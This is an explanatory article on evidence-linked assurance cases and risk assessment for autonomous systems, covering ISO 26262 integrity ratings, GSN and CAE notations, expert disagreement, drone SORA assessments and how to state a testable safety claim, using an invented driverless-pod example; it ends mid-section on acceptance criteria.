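# Evidence-linked assurance cases for assessing the risk of autonomous systems

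## What a risk assessment and an assurance case are

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is acceptable safety. Nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and medical devices have had safety cases for years. Developers now also write them for autonomous systems, which are machines that make operating decisions without direct human control. These are mainly driverless vehicles, drones, ships and robots.

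A risk assessment is the work of finding out how a machine could hurt people, how likely and how serious that would be, and what to do about it. It ends in a judgement about risk. A safety case builds on the assessment by setting out the grounds for that judgement, so that someone who took no part in the work can examine them.

### Hazard, risk and operational design domain

Suppose a company wants to run a fleet of driverless pods on public roads. (This example and all its figures are invented.) One pod does not slow down enough as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. This is a hazard, meaning a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm.

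*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) traces the path from a hazard to an injury. On an empty road, the pod's failure to slow hurts nobody, and the hazard stays latent. With a pedestrian in front of the pod, the same failure becomes a hazardous event. If nothing then brings the event under control, such as the pedestrian jumping back or a backup brake firing, the pedestrian is harmed.

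Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Nolte and colleagues break the likelihood down into how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the vehicle operates where it could hurt someone, and the chance that someone or something controls the event. In the simplest model, the chance of an injury on one approach to a crossing is the chance that the pod fails to slow, times the chance that a pedestrian is in its path, times the chance that nothing averts the harm. This assumes that the three are independent, but in real traffic they often affect one another. For example, low evening sun can dazzle a camera at the hour when most people are walking home.

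So a risk figure means little unless we know where and when the pod drives. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also uses the term, and includes time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic among the conditions. The pods' domain might be a list of named roads, in daylight, without snow, below a set speed. Tests in dry daylight would provide little evidence about the pods' risk on a wet night.

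### The steps of a risk assessment

Assessors begin by looking for hazards, usually with a method that keeps them from listing only the ones that come to mind. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, used four guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. The engineers applied each guide word to each function the vehicle had to perform and ended with eight hazards. For the pods' brakes, the same guide words would identify a pod that does not brake, brakes too hard, brakes too weakly, or brakes on and off.

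The next step is to rate each risk. The depot engineers sorted every hazardous event into classes for severity, exposure and controllability, following ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems. A matrix in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how strict the precautions against a malfunction must be. A brake fault is more dangerous at 25 miles per hour among pedestrians than at walking pace behind a fence, so the engineers distinguished two speed ranges and two kinds of surroundings. Below 10 miles per hour, the vehicle could stop within 10 metres and an impact would be mild. Between 10 and 25, it needed more room to stop, and an impact at the top of the range could kill. People could either walk freely in the depot or were kept out of the vehicles' zones.

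When an operator has enough data, assessors can calculate a rate of harm instead of choosing classes. Most ratings of new machines rely at least partly on judgement, and assessors who rate the same hazard often disagree.

The assessors then choose measures to reduce the risk. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the order of preference in ISO 12100, a standard for machinery. Designers should first remove the hazard or limit it by design, for instance with a motor too weak to drive the pod fast. If that is not enough, they should add protective devices, such as a separate obstacle sensor that triggers the brakes. They should use warnings and instructions only for the risk that still remains. The assessors then have to look for hazards again, because a measure can create new ones. For example, an emergency stop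 that protects a pedestrian is dangerous if it leaves the pod standing on a tram line.

Autonomous systems make this order harder to follow. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot arm that works beside people. Permanently limiting its speed and force makes it safer but slower at its job. Limiting them only when a person is near preserves performance, but safety then depends on the robot perceiving the person. The more a machine adapts to its situation, the more its safety depends on perception and prediction, and on assumptions about its surroundings that engineers may not have noticed making.

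Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. The acceptance criterion is the threshold or condition for that decision. The original 2022 text of the EU regulation set a relative standard, calling a risk unreasonable if it exceeded that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. Nolte and colleagues contrast this with the absolute standard implied by dictionaries and everyday speech, where "safe" tends to mean no risk at all. They argue that no automated vehicle could meet the absolute standard, because developers cannot foresee everything that will happen on an open road, and a vehicle cautious enough to make up for that would be much less useful as transport.

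### Claim, argument and evidence

The company now has a table of hazards and ratings, a list of measures and a set of test reports. An outsider could read all of it and still not know why it shows that the system is acceptably safe. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds the same gap in assurance by standards and guidelines, which generally specify the evidence a developer must produce but leave unstated the claims it supports and the argument connecting the two. An assurance case is a written account of the claims, the evidence and the argument.

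A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or an operating record that someone offers in support of a claim. The argument gives the reasons for thinking the evidence is enough to support the claim. For the pods, a very small case might run as follows.

The claim is that a pod with the current software, driving within its speed limit in dry daylight, stops short of an adult who steps onto a marked crossing. The evidence is a series of test-track trials in which the pod stopped short of a moving dummy every time. The argument is that a pod must detect the person and brake hard enough to stop in time, that each trial tested both together, and that the trials covered the speeds and light conditions the pods will meet at real crossings. The argument also assumes that the dummy looks like a person to the pod's sensors, which the case should state explicitly.

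Rushby calls arguments of this kind inductive, meaning that even in a good one, the evidence strongly supports the claim but does not guarantee it. For example, the pod might still fail on the next trial.

A full case has many such pieces. Its top claim is usually something like "the pods are acceptably safe on these roads", which no single test could confirm or refute. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides broad claims into narrower ones until each can be checked directly against evidence.

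### Where safety cases came from

The practice began in industries where a single accident could kill many people. According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry wrote safety cases for its designs after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that British safety law as a whole make those who create a risk responsible for controlling it, and that regulations set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community began to require operators of hazardous plants to produce a "safety report" showing that they had considered their dangerous substances and possible accidents. In 1988 the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the inquiry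 recommended safety cases for the offshore industry.

These early documents were mostly long prose. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers found no good way to fit computer systems into the existing kind of safety case, and they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. The arguments were still hard to find in the text. Rushby quotes three researchers who reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could follow its reasoning. During the 1990s, practitioners came to expect a structured argument, with claims in a hierarchy and evidence at the bottom. The method later spread from safety to security and other properties under the broader term "assurance case".

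Assurance cases are attractive for autonomous systems because these systems can break the assumptions behind older standards. Adler and Klaes observe that an auditor can check whether a developer has produced every document a standard demands, but the reason those documents show the system is safe stays implicit. This matters little while the standard's assumptions hold, for instance that safety functions are simple, but much more when a machine-learning model decides whether an object ahead is a person. Bloomfield and colleagues built an outline case for an experimental autonomous vehicle partly to find out where methods and evidence were missing. Regulators have also taken up the idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. A proposal before that forum required manufacturers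 to document a safety case, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Two notations

Most structured cases use one of two graphical notations. Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club now publishes its definition as *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The consultancy Adelard developed the other and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The two notations differ more in emphasis than in substance. GSN has six core elements and CAE has three, because CAE leaves some things to the accompanying text that GSN shows with separate symbols.

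| What it records | GSN | CAE | In the pod example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Goal | Claim | The pod stops short of an adult on a marked crossing |
| How the support bears on the statement | Strategy | Argument | Each trial tested detection and braking together |
| A reference to a result, analysis or record | Solution | Evidence | The track trial results |
| The scope and the meaning of terms | Context | Text within the claim | Which software, which speeds, what counts as daylight |
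| A statement accepted without support | Assumption | A claim with nothing beneath it | The dummy looks like a person to the sensors |
| A reason for the wording or the approach | Justification | Text within the argument | Why the company tested on a track and not at real crossings |

In GSN, an arrow with a solid head means that one element supports another, and an arrow with a hollow head attaches context, an assumption or a justification. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

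The context row in the table matters because, without context, two readers could accept the same claim and mean different things by it. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) uses the example of a claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Before arguing for the claim, he defines the pump (the one in a particular design document), routine use (use as the user's guide and the treatment guidelines describe it) and "adequately safe" (the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable).

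### What makes a case evidence-linked

A diagram in either notation ends in a reference. Adelard notes that an evidence element will usually summarise a report and link to it, and the report is a document that someone writes after the tests are over. An evidence-linked case goes further by linking the claim to a particular result, the result to the raw data and the method that produced it, and the data to the version of the system and the test conditions.

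The result for the pods is that the vehicle stopped short of the dummy every time. This result depends on the sensor logs and position records of each trial, and on the rules for analysing them, which set how large a gap counted as stopping short and which trials the engineers excluded. "Every time" would mean something else if they had excluded the trials in which the pod detected the dummy late. The logs in turn depend on the software build, the cameras and brakes fitted that day, the condition of the track surface and the light.

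Traceability is the ability to follow this trail from a claim to its data, and back again. *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) lists capturing traceability between safety claims and evidence as one of the motives for structured arguments. Tracing from data to claims is as useful as tracing from claims to data. If the company learns that one batch of cameras was faulty, it can find the trials that used them and then every claim that depends on the results. Adler and Klaes describe a format, the Digital Dependability Identity, that extends the links to engineering models. It joins a machine-readable assurance case to the hazard assessment, the system design and the analyses of how faults spread, so that an auditor can see how the engineers arrived at a given assumption.

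The GSN standard states that the notation only documents an argument that somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. Links to evidence don't establish this either. Suppose the dummy wore a pale jacket, and the pods' cameras are bad at detecting dark coats. Every link in the case can be intact, and the pods will still fail to stop for some of the people who step onto the crossing. Adler and Klaes describe a similar problem in a factory, where an infrared camera can detect workers only if their body heat is detectable through what they are wearing.

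A claim can also be true although nobody kept the records to support it, and then an outsider can only take the company's word for it. If the pods' records are available, a sceptical reader can look up what the dummy wore, see that no trial used a dark coat, and ask for a trial with one.

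## Where judgement enters a risk assessment, and how far assessors disagree

A rating in a risk assessment may leave no record that a sceptical reader can check, unlike the pods' crossing trials, which left logs. Engineers might put a pod's failure to slow in the highest severity class and a middling exposure class in the hazard table, without noting how they arrived at either. Before anyone can link such a rating to evidence, they have to work out which parts of it came from evidence.

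### Finding the judgements

One way to find where judgement enters an assessment is to start from the final rating and trace each input back to its source. The pods' top speed comes from a measurement. Their stopping distance on a wet road comes from a calculation that another engineer can repeat. The number of people who step onto a given crossing each day could come from a count, but if nobody has counted them, the assessors estimated it in a meeting. How badly a pod would injure one of those people depends on its speed at impact, which depends in turn on how late the brakes act. The assessors may have assumed that delay too.

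It then helps to ask whether a second competent team with the same documents could have chosen a different value, and how much that would change the final rating. If the rating would stay the same, the input is not worth a long argument. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that the depot engineers used, most of the inputs do affect the rating.

### The ISO 26262 ratings

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) sets out the classes in the standard's 2011 edition. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3, which includes deaths. Life-threatening injuries can be S2 or S3, so assessors have to judge how likely the victim is to survive.

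Exposure is about how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E1 means less than once a year for the great majority of drivers, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more for an average driver, and E4 almost every drive. Controllability is about whether people can still avoid the harm. In class C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users usually can. In C2 at least 90 per cent can, and in C3 fewer than 90 per cent. (Exposure and controllability also have a zero class, for situations that are incredible or that people can generally control.)

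Integrity level D in the standard's matrix has the strictest requirements, and level A has the least strict. QM, for "quality management", means that the standard adds no requirements of its own.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
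| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The level in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A change of one class in any input therefore moves the result by one level, until it reaches QM. If one team rates the pods' failure to slow as S3, E4 and C3, it gets D. A second team that rates each input one class lower, as S2, E3 and C2, gets A. The two teams need not find each other's ratings absurd to end up at opposite ends of the scale.

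A higher level requires more work. For testing software units, the standard highly recommends comparing the code with the model it is based on only from level C upwards, and injecting faults only at level D. Khastgir and colleagues note that such work is expensive, which gives the industry an incentive to prefer low levels. They think this sometimes makes ratings inconsistent.

Assessors also have to decide what counts as one situation before they assign any classes. "A pedestrian on a crossing" might occur on almost every trip and be rated E4. If the assessors split it into crossings in daylight, at dusk and in rain, some of these situations will be rarer, and each of those may be rated a class lower, which would lower the integrity level too. The depot engineers made such a choice when they separated two speed ranges and two kinds of surroundings. They had good reasons, but a reader can't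 check the choice from the ratings alone.

### Controllability without a driver

Controllability made good sense for a car with a human driver. If the engine surges, the driver can brake. Researchers can test whether drivers meet the 90 and 99 per cent thresholds by putting a sample of them in that situation and counting how many stop in time.

Khastgir and colleagues observe that the argument about controllability changes for a pod because there is no driver to act as a fallback. That leaves the pedestrian, who may not have noticed the pod, and perhaps a passenger near an emergency stop button, who may be looking at a phone.

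The definition can be read in several ways here. One team could choose C3 throughout, since no one aboard can steer, and severity and exposure alone would then decide the level. Another could choose C1, because the pod is slow and most people can step out of its way. For a severe and frequent event, C3 gives level D and C1 gives level B. A third team could count the pod's own emergency braking as control. The rating would then describe the machine instead of the people around it, and the reasoning would be circular, because the emergency brake would lower the integrity level and so relax the requirements on the systems that include the brake.

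### An experiment with twelve practitioners

Khastgir and colleagues tested how far practitioners disagree about this kind of vehicle. Their pod was a real research subject, unlike the invented fleet in this example. It was fully autonomous, with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour, an emergency stop button, no steering wheel and no safety driver.

Twelve people took part, all with experience of automotive safety assessment. Eight called themselves functional safety specialists and had joined the international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The other four were development or systems engineers. Most worked for car industry suppliers. The researchers split them into three groups of four and gave each group the same two hazardous events: the pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should not. Each group had to agree on the three classes and the resulting level.

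The groups worked in four rounds of 25 minutes. The researchers reshuffled them after the first and third rounds, leaving only the moderators in place. In the first two rounds, the groups used the standard's table and their own judgement. Before the third, they received written rules for severity and controllability. For example, a pod's collision with a pedestrian approaching at walking pace is rated S1 below 11 kilometres per hour, S2 from 11 to 16, and S3 above that. The controllability rules used the pod's braking power, its speed, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision.

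| Round | Rules | Pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, two steps from lowest to highest | Three different levels, two steps from lowest to highest |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two steps apart | A, A and A |

The largest disagreement was in round two, over the collision. Two groups thought it needed the standard's second-strictest level, while the third thought it needed no additional requirements from the standard. All three had rated severity S3, so the difference came entirely from their ratings of exposure and controllability.

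The researchers had expected the rules to bring the ratings closer together, but in round three they did not. For the collision, the groups had all chosen S3 in round two but split between S2 and S3 in round three. Controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them for both events. To save time, the researchers had handed out a shortened set of rules that omitted details such as the type of collision. The participants' feedback suggests that the ratings diverged because each group filled in the missing details with different assumptions.

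The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they and other experts had concluded that it would almost certainly be E4. For the collision, however, exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability, and exposure was one of the main sources of disagreement.

The only full agreement, on unintended braking in round four, is also weaker than it looks. All three groups arrived at A, but two had rated severity S1 and the third S2, so the third must have been a class lower on exposure and controllability taken together. These differences, which may have been errors, cancelled out in the sum, so the matching ratings don't reflect a shared view of the event.

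Three groups are far too few to estimate how often practitioners disagree in general. The groups also drew on the same twelve people, so their ratings were not independent, and the participants had little information about the pod compared with a real project team. No comparison group did all four rounds without rules, so practice or fatigue from rating the same events four times could account for some of the change. The experiment does show that experienced people using the same table can differ by three levels on the same event.

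Agreement among assessors also does not show that their ratings are correct. Some of the controllability rules are hard to defend. When an obstacle is less than six metres and less than a second away, and the pod has strong brakes, a pod travelling at 11 to 16 kilometres per hour is rated easier to control than a slower one. Three groups who followed that rule perfectly would have agreed on a doubtful rating. Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet established whether the rules were valid.

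### When an expert's estimate deserves weight

If three groups give three different levels, at most one of them can be right. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) ask more generally when anyone should trust an expert's estimate of the risk of a major accident. They compare the task to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. A good guesser comes close to the true number and also knows how far off the guess might be, so when he says he is 90 per cent sure of a range, it contains the true number nine times out of ten.

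Experts might judge risk better than other people because they have more information. Rae and Alexander find little support for this where accidents are rare, since there are too few past cases to learn from. Even in favourable conditions, the advantage can be small. In one study they cite, insurance underwriters estimated mortality risks of the kind they handled at work and did only slightly better than lay people. When nobody could know the answer until later, the experts' advantage disappeared, but they still gave narrower ranges than lay people.

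Some people might also be better at forecasting in general. A large forecasting tournament identified people who predicted events unusually well, but its questions were mostly about the news, especially politics, so the winners may just have known more about current affairs. Identifying good forecasters also requires a record of their past forecasts, and serious accidents are too rare to provide one.

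The strongest argument for relying on experts is that they understand the mechanism. An engineer who knows how tyres, brakes and road surfaces behave can calculate a stopping distance that a layperson could only guess. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing where the causes are local and well understood, and that the advantage shrinks as it becomes less clear what belongs in the model. The pods' brake engineer is worth consulting about how far a pod travels after the brakes engage, but she may know no more than the street's residents about how often a child will run out from between two parked cars.

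Feedback explains much of the difference. People become skilled at a task when they find out soon and clearly whether they were right. The brake engineer can check an estimate by measuring at the track. Someone who estimates that a fleet will kill one person per hundred million kilometres will probably never learn whether the estimate was right, so twenty years of making such estimates won't make them better at it.

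How an assessor asks a question also affects the answer. People who start from one figure tend to stay too close to it, so it is better to ask for an upper and a lower bound before asking for a best estimate. A problem described with many details about operator error and few about mechanical failure will draw answers dominated by operator error. Experts who choose the same phrase, such as "medium likelihood", often have quite different probabilities in mind, which is a problem for rating scales made of words.

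### Combining several opinions

Asking more than one expert helps because averaging their estimates can cancel some of their errors. Suppose the true number of brake faults a year is 10, and two engineers guess 4 and 14. Their errors are 6 and 4, or 5 on average. The mean of their guesses is 9, which is off by only 1, because one guess is too low and the other too high. If they had guessed 14 and 18, the mean would be 16, with an error of 6, the same as the average of their separate errors. So averaging never gives a larger error than you would expect from picking one expert at random, and it often gives a much smaller one.

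Discussion is less certain to help. Experts can correct one another's reasoning and share what they know, but groups also move towards the view of the majority or the most confident member. The participants in Khastgir and colleagues' study worked by consensus, so each group's rating may hide disagreement among its members.

Researchers have proposed many methods of combining opinions that are more elaborate than a simple average, including fuzzy logic, neural networks and Bayesian belief networks, which link causes to effects through conditional probabilities. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that any of these methods forecasts risk better. A review they cite identified more than thirty papers on maritime accidents that fed expert opinions into Bayesian belief networks. Most suggested that the method was more objective or less biased, but none gave evidence that it was more accurate.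 Crewless ships have a much shorter accident record than the crewed ships in those papers, so anyone who builds such a network for them will have to take more of the probabilities from opinion and will have fewer accidents to test the result against.

A lack of evidence does not prove that the elaborate methods fail. Rae and Alexander object that the methods take time and money, make the result look more authoritative, and hide the assumptions where even the experts may not recognise them.

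Assessors can't always average their ratings, though. Integrity levels are ordered labels, so the mean of C, C and QM has no clear meaning. Assessors can instead keep all three ratings on file with the reasons for each. The spread puts a lower limit on how uncertain the result is, and that information is lost if the report gives only the agreed rating.

### Measured and judged inputs in drone assessments

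Drone regulators have gone further than the car industry in replacing opinion with measurement. Their main method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adopted it in September 2025.

An operator first looks up a ground risk class in a table, using the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people living below. Safety measures such as a parachute can lower the class. The operator then finds an air risk class based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together, the two classes give a level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator must demonstrate before flying. The aim is to keep deaths on the ground below a fixed rate per flight hour.

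EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) and JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) show where each input comes from.

| Input | Source of the value | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Size and top speed | The designer's figures | Very little |
| People on the ground | A population map, or a description in words if no acceptable map exists | Which map and grid to use, and whether to correct them |
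| Credit for safety measures | The operator's declaration, test or operating data, or an outside check, depending on the level of assurance | How far a measure reduces the risk |
| Air risk class | A decision tree covering altitude, type of airspace, airports and towns | Whether the category fits the local traffic |
| Chance that a drone escapes its area | A value built into the method | The value itself |

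The air risk class is a judgement by design. EASA describes it as a "qualitative classification" of how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft, and warns that the actual risk in a given place could be very different. Credit for safety measures can also depend on the applicant's judgement. At the lowest of JARUS's three levels of assurance, the applicant declares that a measure works well enough, and shows the evidence only if the authority asks for it.

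EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) describe limits even in population density, which looks like the most solid of these inputs. The recommended European map comes from the 2021 census, which records where people live, so it roughly shows where they are at night. By day it may show too many people in a residential suburb and too few in a city centre, and it can miss the crowd on a beach or in a stadium altogether. The night-time figures are also partly estimates, because researchers took counts for one-kilometre squares and spread them over 100-metre squares according to the volume of residential buildings. EASA recommends using a second map, of land use, to flag places where the first is likely to be too low.

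The size of the squares has also been disputed. Cernan, Denele and Markert, two consultants and a drone operator's employee who wrote before EASA adopted the method, describe a single house with four residents. On a grid of one-kilometre squares, the density there is 4 people per square kilometre. On the 200-metre grid that SORA suggests for low flights, each square covers 0.04 square kilometres, so the density is 100. For a drone up to three metres across, this raises the ground risk class from 3 to 5, although the same people live in the same place and the drone is no more likely to fall.

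The jump matters because an operator must use the highest density anywhere in the area at risk. In a similar example with five residents, Cernan and colleagues calculate that the flight needs level IV, where the previous version of SORA required level III. The method's written description would put the same countryside in a lower density band than the map does. Cernan and colleagues propose averaging each square with its eight neighbours when that lowers the class. They want the averaging to be optional because it can raise the class elsewhere. The obvious objection is that operators would use it only when it helps them. The version that EASA adopted keeps both the 200-metre grid and the highest-density rule.

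More accurate data would not settle this argument. If a drone is equally likely to come down anywhere in the area, the chance that it hits someone depends on the average population density. Using the maximum density protects the family in the one house, who bear more of the risk than anybody else. The choice between average and maximum depends on who deserves protection, and setting the grid size makes that choice even if nobody discusses it.

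The banded classes also hide differences that a calculation would reveal. Sedov, Polishchuk and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Assessment of Urban Airspace Operations*, compared possible delivery routes across the Swedish town of Norrköping, using the earlier version of SORA. Every route began and ended in densely populated areas, so all received ground risk class 6. The calculated death rate on the direct route was over six times that on the longest detour around the town, but the classification gives an operator with approval for class 6 no reason to take the detour.

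### The dispute over flyaways

A flyaway happens when a drone leaves its permitted area and nobody can bring it down. SORA does not require operators to state how often this happens to them. According to *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025), JARUS assumes for the basic level of containment that a drone leaves its area once in 1,000 flight hours, and that the system for ending the flight fails one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives one flyaway in 10,000 flight hours.

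Franken and colleagues wrote for the Dutch association of professional drone operators, which considers the assumed rate of 100 flyaways per million flight hours far too pessimistic. They collected records from 37 members and four large foreign operators, and found one flyaway in 1,411,183 flight hours. That is about 0.7 per million hours, although they report it as 1.4 per million.

These data have weaknesses. The operators volunteered them, and the association published only the total because the individual figures are commercially sensitive. Its members had recorded flights, not hours, so Franken and colleagues assumed that an average flight lasts twenty minutes. The operators also have an interest in a low rate, which would spare them the cost of extra equipment for ending flights. As a cross-check, the paper takes figures from the manufacturer DJI on how often its drones leave their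 area, and assumes that one in ten of those cases becomes a flyaway. That assumption comes from JARUS, whose assumptions the paper set out to challenge. The result, 1.75 per million hours, is close to the misprinted figure but two and a half times the correct one.

Even so, under-reporting does not easily explain so wide a gap. At JARUS's rate, these operators would have had about 141 flyaways and failed to report 140 of them.

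The two sides may also be describing different things. JARUS describes its assumptions as "expected to be both credible and conservative" across many kinds of operation, so a low average among trained professionals does not refute them. Franken and colleagues report that members lost control of their drones on numerous occasions, and credit the pilots' training with keeping those incidents from becoming flyaways. That record is much less reassuring for a drone that flies with no pilot ready to step in.

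Franken and colleagues challenge their critics to produce better data, and say that no national aviation authority has collected any. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the regulator is working with JARUS on other foundations of the method, updating the accident data and validating the assumptions behind the safety targets.

### Why judgement persists

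The flyaway dispute has lasted because flyaways are rare and companies own the records. Both obstacles are common with autonomous systems. Serious accidents are so rare that a fleet may drive for years without having enough of them to estimate a rate. The companies with the most data on near misses are often competitors and have reasons not to share it.

Autonomous systems are also new. To estimate how often a driverless pod misjudges a cyclist, an assessor can look at human drivers, other companies' vehicles or a simulation, but must judge how closely each resembles the pod. Rae and Alexander warn that relying on past events in this way can mislead experts, because the old cases do not match the new circumstances, and can also make them overconfident.

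Software updates make it even harder to build up a track record, because they can change how the system behaves. A pod updated last night may respond differently to a pedestrian this morning, so someone has to judge how much of last month's driving still counts as evidence.

### Whether numbers only hide the judgement

The census map, the grid and the flyaway rate all rely on judgements, and a sceptic could argue that figures to several decimal places make those judgements harder to notice than a rating of "medium" would. Rae and Alexander take a similar view. They recommend describing risks more and quantifying them less, since a sophisticated calculation can make people more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

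Sedov and colleagues want regulators to require calculated death rates, but they also point out that operators could manipulate these rates. Suppose a drone takes ten minutes to cross a crowded district, and the operator adds fifty minutes of circling over empty fields. The expected number of deaths per flight hour falls to about a sixth, but the people in the district are exactly as likely to be hit. To prevent this, Sedov and colleagues would allow only the shortest route for any given level of risk.

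But the trick came to light because critics could read the formula, whereas a rating of "medium" alone would have given them nothing to calculate with. Cernan and colleagues could work out how the 200-metre grid affects the assessment of a lone farmhouse because the method specifies both the grid and the table. The Dutch operators could dispute JARUS's rate of one flyaway in 10,000 hours because JARUS had given a specific figure, and anyone who doubts the operators can calculate how many unreported flyaways it would take to prove them wrong.

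Judgements expressed in words can also be tested, if assessors record them in enough detail. Suppose the pod company's engineers rate exposure at a certain crossing as E3. They could record that they assumed a pedestrian steps out in front of a pod about once a month, that nobody has counted, that one of the four engineers argued for E4, and that E4 would raise the integrity level from B to C. A reader could then see that filming the crossing for an afternoon might settle the rating. Filming can't settle whether to protect the average person or the most exposed one, so assessors can only record who made that choice and what reasons they gave.

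## Stating a risk claim that data could refute

Once the pod company's engineers have rated the hazards and recorded their reasons, they have to write the claim that the assurance case will defend. "The pods are safe" is too broad for data to settle, because the company could say that no vehicle is free of risk even after a pod hit someone, and a critic could attribute the absence of such accidents to luck.

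Suppose the company decides to start on a university campus instead of public roads, and limits the pods to 25 km/h. Its engineers write this claim (the figures, like the rest of the example, are invented):

*On the campus, within the operational design domain, and with the hardware and software listed in the case, the pods have fewer than one injury collision with a pedestrian per million kilometres.*

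They add that the evidence must support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Four collisions in a million kilometres would be a good reason to reject the claim. If the true rate were exactly one per million kilometres and the collisions were independent, the chance of four or more in that distance would be about 2 per cent.

### The parts of the claim

The company first has to define the harm, for example by stating whether a bruise counts as an injury or only something that needs a doctor. The definition can change the result considerably. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's driverless taxis had a rate 80 per cent lower than human drivers for crashes with any reported injury, but 55 per cent lower for crashes reported to the police.

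In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that collisions should count even when someone else was legally at fault. They imagine a robotaxi fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are, with the driver behind at fault every time. On the campus, the company should count a collision even if the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

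The rate also needs a unit of exposure. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out that US crash reports don't include mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate from them alone. The unit could be kilometres, hours or trips, and each creates different incentives. At a steady 25 km/h, one injury per million kilometres is one per 40,000 hours. If the pods averaged 10 km/h, the same rate per kilometre would be one per 100,000 hours, which would look much safer. The company could also lower its rate per kilometre by running empty pods round the campus at night.

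Engineers can test the pods more easily if they also express the limit per conflict, meaning a situation in which a pod and a pedestrian will collide unless one of them brakes or moves aside. If the pods have one conflict every 100 kilometres, a limit of one injury per million kilometres becomes one injury per 10,000 conflicts. The main claim should stay in kilometres, however, because the number and difficulty of conflicts can change. If conflicts double when students return in the autumn, pods that handle each one as well as before will have twice as many injuries per kilometre. A more cautious pod might also avoid the easy conflicts and be left with the hard ones, so its injury rate per conflict could rise while the campus became safer.

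The operational design domain has to be just as definite, and the European Union requires manufacturers to describe it in the documents they submit for approval. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that an automated vehicle also has to notice when it has left its domain. Suppose heavy rain starts and a pod hits someone before it can pull over. If the company excludes that collision because heavy rain is outside the domain, it ignores one of the times when the pods are most dangerous. The claim should also cover the time a pod takes to stop safely after leaving its domain.

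The claim applies to one configuration of hardware and software because updates can change how the pods behave. EU rules require a new version identifier when an alteration changes what a unit does in a way the regulation covers.

The confidence level describes the strength of the evidence about the pods' collision rate. At 95 per cent, a fleet whose true rate is at or above the limit would wrongly pass the test at most 5 times in 100. The company could make the test easier to pass by raising the limit or lowering the confidence level, so it should fix both before it sees the results.

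### Choosing an acceptance criterion

The company still has to explain why its limit is one injury per million kilometres rather than ten. Regulators and developers use four main kinds of acceptance criterion.

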